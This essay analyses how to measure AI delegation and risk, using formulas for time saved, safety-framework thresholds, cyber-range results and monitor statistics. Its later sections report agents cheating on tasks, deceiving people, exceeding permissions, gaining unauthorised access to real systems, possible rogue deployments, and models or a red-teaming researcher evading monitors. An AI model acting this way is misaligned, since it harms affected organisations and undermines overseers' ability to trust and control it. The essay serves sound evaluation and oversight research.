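Suppose a job takes a person *H* hours by hand. To delegate it, they spend *B* hours briefing an agent and *R* hours reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and repairing a failed attempt takes *F* hours. On average, delegation saves time if:

*B* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × *F* < *H*

OpenAI's GDPval formula is similar, but it includes the AI's working time and leaves out the time spent briefing it. The agent's running time doesn't count here because the person can do something else while the agent works.

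Take a four-hour job that needs 15 minutes of briefing, 45 minutes of review and, if the agent fails, four hours of repair:

| Success rate | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 hours | None |
| 50% | 3 hours | 25% |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 55% |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 70% |
| 100% | 1 hour | 75% |

Solving the inequality for *p* shows that delegation saves time when the success rate is above 1 − (*H* − *B* − *R*) ÷ *F*, or 25% in this case. This threshold depends heavily on the repair time. If a repair takes six hours, because the person first has to understand the agent's code, the agent must succeed more than half the time. If a repair takes one hour, delegation saves time even if every attempt fails.

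The unaided completion share is therefore only a rough guide to the labour saved. At an 80% success rate, the person saves 55% of their time, because briefing and review take an hour whether or not the agent succeeds. The line share is a much worse guide. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% more than doubles the time saved, but if each repair replaces a tenth of the lines, the line share rises only from 95% to 98%.

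Human time spent per accepted job, compared with the time the job takes by hand, would be a better measure than either share. If nobody has recorded that time, the completion share weighted by hours is probably the best substitute.

### Errors that get past the review

So far the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that they catch a fraction *d* of failures, and that each one they miss eventually costs the equivalent of *L* hours. The expected cost of delegating becomes:

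*B* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *F* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

If the reviewer catches 90% of failures and each missed failure adds 40 hours of work, delegating the four-hour job takes an average of 2.5 hours of human time at an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, delegating takes 4.8 hours, so the person should do the job by hand.

A longer review can change the answer when errors waste a lot of time. If a missed failure wastes 400 hours and the agent still succeeds 80% of the time, the expected total time is 9.7 hours, far more than doing the job by hand. If doubling the review to 90 minutes raised the share of failures caught from 90% to 99%, the total would fall to 3.3 hours. With a 40-hour loss, the same extra review would take slightly more time than it saved.

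Very serious errors can rule out delegation even to an agent that almost always succeeds, if the agent and its reviewer together let through more of them than a person would make. With a 99% success rate and the 45-minute review, one failure gets through in every 1,000 jobs. If each missed failure loses 4,000 hours, the expected time for a delegated job is about five hours, which is more than the job takes by hand. But if a person working by hand made an equally serious mistake just as often, that would add four hours to the expected time for doing the job by hand, and delegation would again take less time.

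Limiting what the agent can reach is another way to reduce *L*. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes an agent's risk as a combination of how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do, and suggests limiting the damage by controlling the agent's environment. The company held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defences improve, so whether a capability is acceptable can depend on the setting.

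### Why cheap checks justify low success rates

Some work takes hours to do and almost no time to check. Suppose a person spends five minutes asking an agent to make a program faster, and an automatic test confirms whether the result is faster and gives the same output. Doing the work by hand would take four hours. Even if the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, delegation reduces the expected human time to about 3 hours 40 minutes. If the agent can try ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65%, and the expected time falls to about an hour and a half. In practice, agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the gain from retrying would usually be smaller.

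Agents do best on work where progress is easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects of this kind that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program or making one run faster. The agents were much weaker at problems that called for strategic judgment.

However, the check has to be hard to fool. METR also found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. A person relying on a check that the agent could fool would miss these disguised failures and overestimate the success rate.

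### What safety thresholds count

Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protections. Their thresholds mostly concern whole outcomes rather than the amount of code AI writes. They differ in which outcome they use and how much human help they allow.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "end-to-end", given only a high-level goal. The second route limits the initial instructions as well as help during the work, so a model that needed a detailed plan from an expert wouldn't qualify this way.

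OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company placed at this level, describes the threshold more plainly as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, this wording is easier to satisfy, because an agent that needed one correction in a hundred steps would pass it but fail the stricter version. Anyone comparing companies' announcements has to check which wording a test used.

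Developers more often describe automated AI research in terms of pace. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research, even though AI is automating some components.

Google's two findings are compatible. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

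Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a* ÷ *s*)

Here *a* is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If it does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the process becomes 5.3 times as fast. The less human work remains, the more the process speeds up when AI takes over a given amount of it. Counting automated components is therefore a poor way to estimate acceleration, though the law assumes that the parts happen one after another and that nobody changes the plan.

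### The human share of research decisions

Whole research tasks are a better unit for this risk than components. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

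Decisions about what to build next need a separate count from completed tasks. Suppose two labs each have 100 research tasks and five of these decisions. At one lab, AI completes 95 of the tasks and people make all five decisions. At the other, AI completes 80 tasks and makes three of the decisions. The first lab would rank as more autonomous by share of tasks completed, but people have given up more control at the second.

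Chan and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in high-stakes decisions. They point out that these decisions could become more consequential as progress speeds up, because developing the next model might lead to a much larger jump in ability than it does today. If automation greatly reduced the number of researchers, a handful of people could make these decisions with few checks.

Counting who approved a decision isn't enough. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and the company considers this form of supervision fallible. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but the approval record looks the same whether people examined each request or clicked through it. A useful measure would also include how often people reject or change what the AI proposes, and whether later review finds that they should have.

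Measuring both tasks and decisions can still miss an acceleration like the rough doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, where AI was still mostly assisting researchers. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Progress itself must therefore be measured too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) takes a broad approach of this kind, with figures for agent use, researchers' time, lines of code changed, experiments and an index of model capability.

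### Steps reached and objectives achieved

Misuse risk depends most on whether an AI can take a harmful project from beginning to end. If it can do everything except one difficult part, an attacker still needs someone with the skill to do that part.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes an earlier range with a 32-step attack. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six of ten. If every step had the same independent chance of success, those results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. Someone who looked only at steps could easily have dismissed that gain of about two percentage points, even though it would have doubled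 the number of completed attacks.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a harder range called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs that achieved the whole objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
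| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Tests of separate skills had shown a much smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra averaged 100% on both. On Zero Energy, one model never succeeded and the other always did. The tests differ in other ways too, but they illustrate how little scores on separate skills can show about a model's ability to complete a whole task.

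AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, which may matter a good deal, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A setup error in AISI's network gave the models extra access at the start. All the runs used the same network, so even 12 successes out of 12 are limited evidence about other networks.

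Attackers also face a different version of the delegation inequality. They can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, they don't have to repair failures, and other people bear most of the damage. If a model cost $168 per attempt and succeeded one time in ten, each success would cost $1,680 on average. A criminal could therefore accept a success rate too low for an honest business, unless failed attempts alerted defenders.

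Steps are still useful as an early warning. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive expected it to last much longer than it did. From a completion rate of zero, testers can't tell whether a model failed near the beginning or just before the end. Recording the steps each model reached would help them anticipate success, even though the completed objective is the better measure of danger.

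### Harm that completion counts leave out

An agent can do serious damage whether or not it completes the job. If it deleted a customer database while trying to fix a bug, a completion count would record only whether the agent fixed the bug.

Anthropic describes four similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations measured whether the models could complete their tasks, and a pass or fail would not have revealed the access. Anthropic found three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, an effort that few other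 developers could afford.

Harmful actions can also raise a completion rate. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have traced such behaviour partly to training by trial and error, where a model may learn to earn its reward by cheating or doing something harmful. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents after they breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and called the behaviour score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme. METR found that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. A company that selected models by completion rate alone could end up favouring this behaviour.

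A completion count also misses work that nobody requested. METR judged in its spring assessment that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also judged that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The unaided completion share would exclude such activity because it is calculated from a list of jobs that people gave the AI.

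These are good reasons not to use completed work as the only measure of risk, but they don't justify counting lines instead. Harmful and harmless lines count equally in a line share, and an agent can do damage by running commands without writing any code that lasts.

### More output than people can review

The number of failures can also grow while the completion share rises. Suppose an agent goes from 100 jobs a week to 1,000 and its completion share improves from 90% to 98%. Failures double from 10 to 20 a week. If each review takes 45 minutes, checking every job now requires nearly 19 full-time reviewers instead of about two. If the company hires no more reviewers, they must either skip most of the jobs or spend only a few minutes on each, and they will probably catch a smaller share of the failures.

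*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to follow what their agents are doing.

More staff or better tools don't guarantee more oversight. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity to oversee AI research from the oversight people carry out, because a company may decide that checking costs too much. The share of work reviewed is therefore stronger evidence of oversight than the hours available for review, and a test of how many planted errors reviewers catch is stronger still.

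### What counts of single actions add

In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions, and its safeguards blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total, according to oversight figures it published in September. Reading a billion decisions at one second each would take more than 1,700 people working full time for the month. At this volume, much of the checking has to be automatic and happen as the agents act.

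Even when blocks are rare per decision, a long job can have a substantial chance of containing one. If blocks occurred independently, the chance of at least one would be about 0.21% for a job with 100 decisions and about 19% for a job with 10,000. In practice blocks probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer jobs would contain any, and some would contain several. Publishing the share of jobs with at least one block would show how much they cluster.

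The block rate depends on both the agents and the safeguards, so it could rise because agents behave worse or because the company makes its monitor stricter. Some blocked decisions may have been harmless, and the rate excludes harmful decisions that the monitor misses. Assuming every block was justified, a monitor that caught 90% of harmful decisions would have missed about 2,400 in August, and one that caught half would have missed more than 21,000. An agent could also lower the rate without becoming safer by splitting its work into many trivial steps.

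Testing the monitor separately can reduce this uncertainty. METR had one of its researchers act as a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, and the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors, because the models write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

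The protection that monitoring provides may be weakening. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of this because the model is also harder to monitor. Total risk also depends on use. If flags per task halved but people gave the model more than twice as many tasks, the total number of flags would rise.

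### Comparing the units

Larger units are generally more valid measures of delegation, but they cost more and produce results later. Tests built from large units can also stop being informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low but is less confident in that rating, because models now do too well on its best task-based tests for the results to set a useful limit. Kinniment and colleagues at METR likewise say that abilities relevant to AI research get harder to measure as they improve.

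Records of real work also vary in how hard they are to compile. Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers and the distribution of compute fairly easy for companies to track, records of researchers' time somewhat harder, and retrospective reviews of oversight the most demanding. How soon outsiders can see any of these records depends on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

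The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each measure. Validity is how well the count tracks delegation or risk, and gaming is improving the number without improving what it is meant to measure.

| Thing counted | Validity | Cost | Ease of gaming | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or lines | Poor for delegation and risk, good for adoption | Very low once logging exists | Very easy, by writing longer code | Immediate |
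| Single agent actions | Poor for delegation, good for harm during a job if the monitor is reliable | Low per action, high in total | Fairly easy, by adding trivial actions or relaxing the monitor | Immediate |
| Merged changes | Fair for delegation if the record includes corrections | Moderate | Fairly easy, by splitting changes or reviewing less | Days, or months if later repairs count |
| Completed jobs, with human time | Best for delegation, useful for AI research, misses side effects | High | Harder, though a company can choose easier jobs | Days to weeks |
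| Important decisions made by people | Good for control over AI research if people really examine them | Moderate | Easy, by approving without reading | Weeks to months |
| Whole projects or attack objectives | Best for misuse and for long unaided work | Very high | Hard if the judge inspects the result closely | Late, since the rate can stay at zero until models suddenly succeed |
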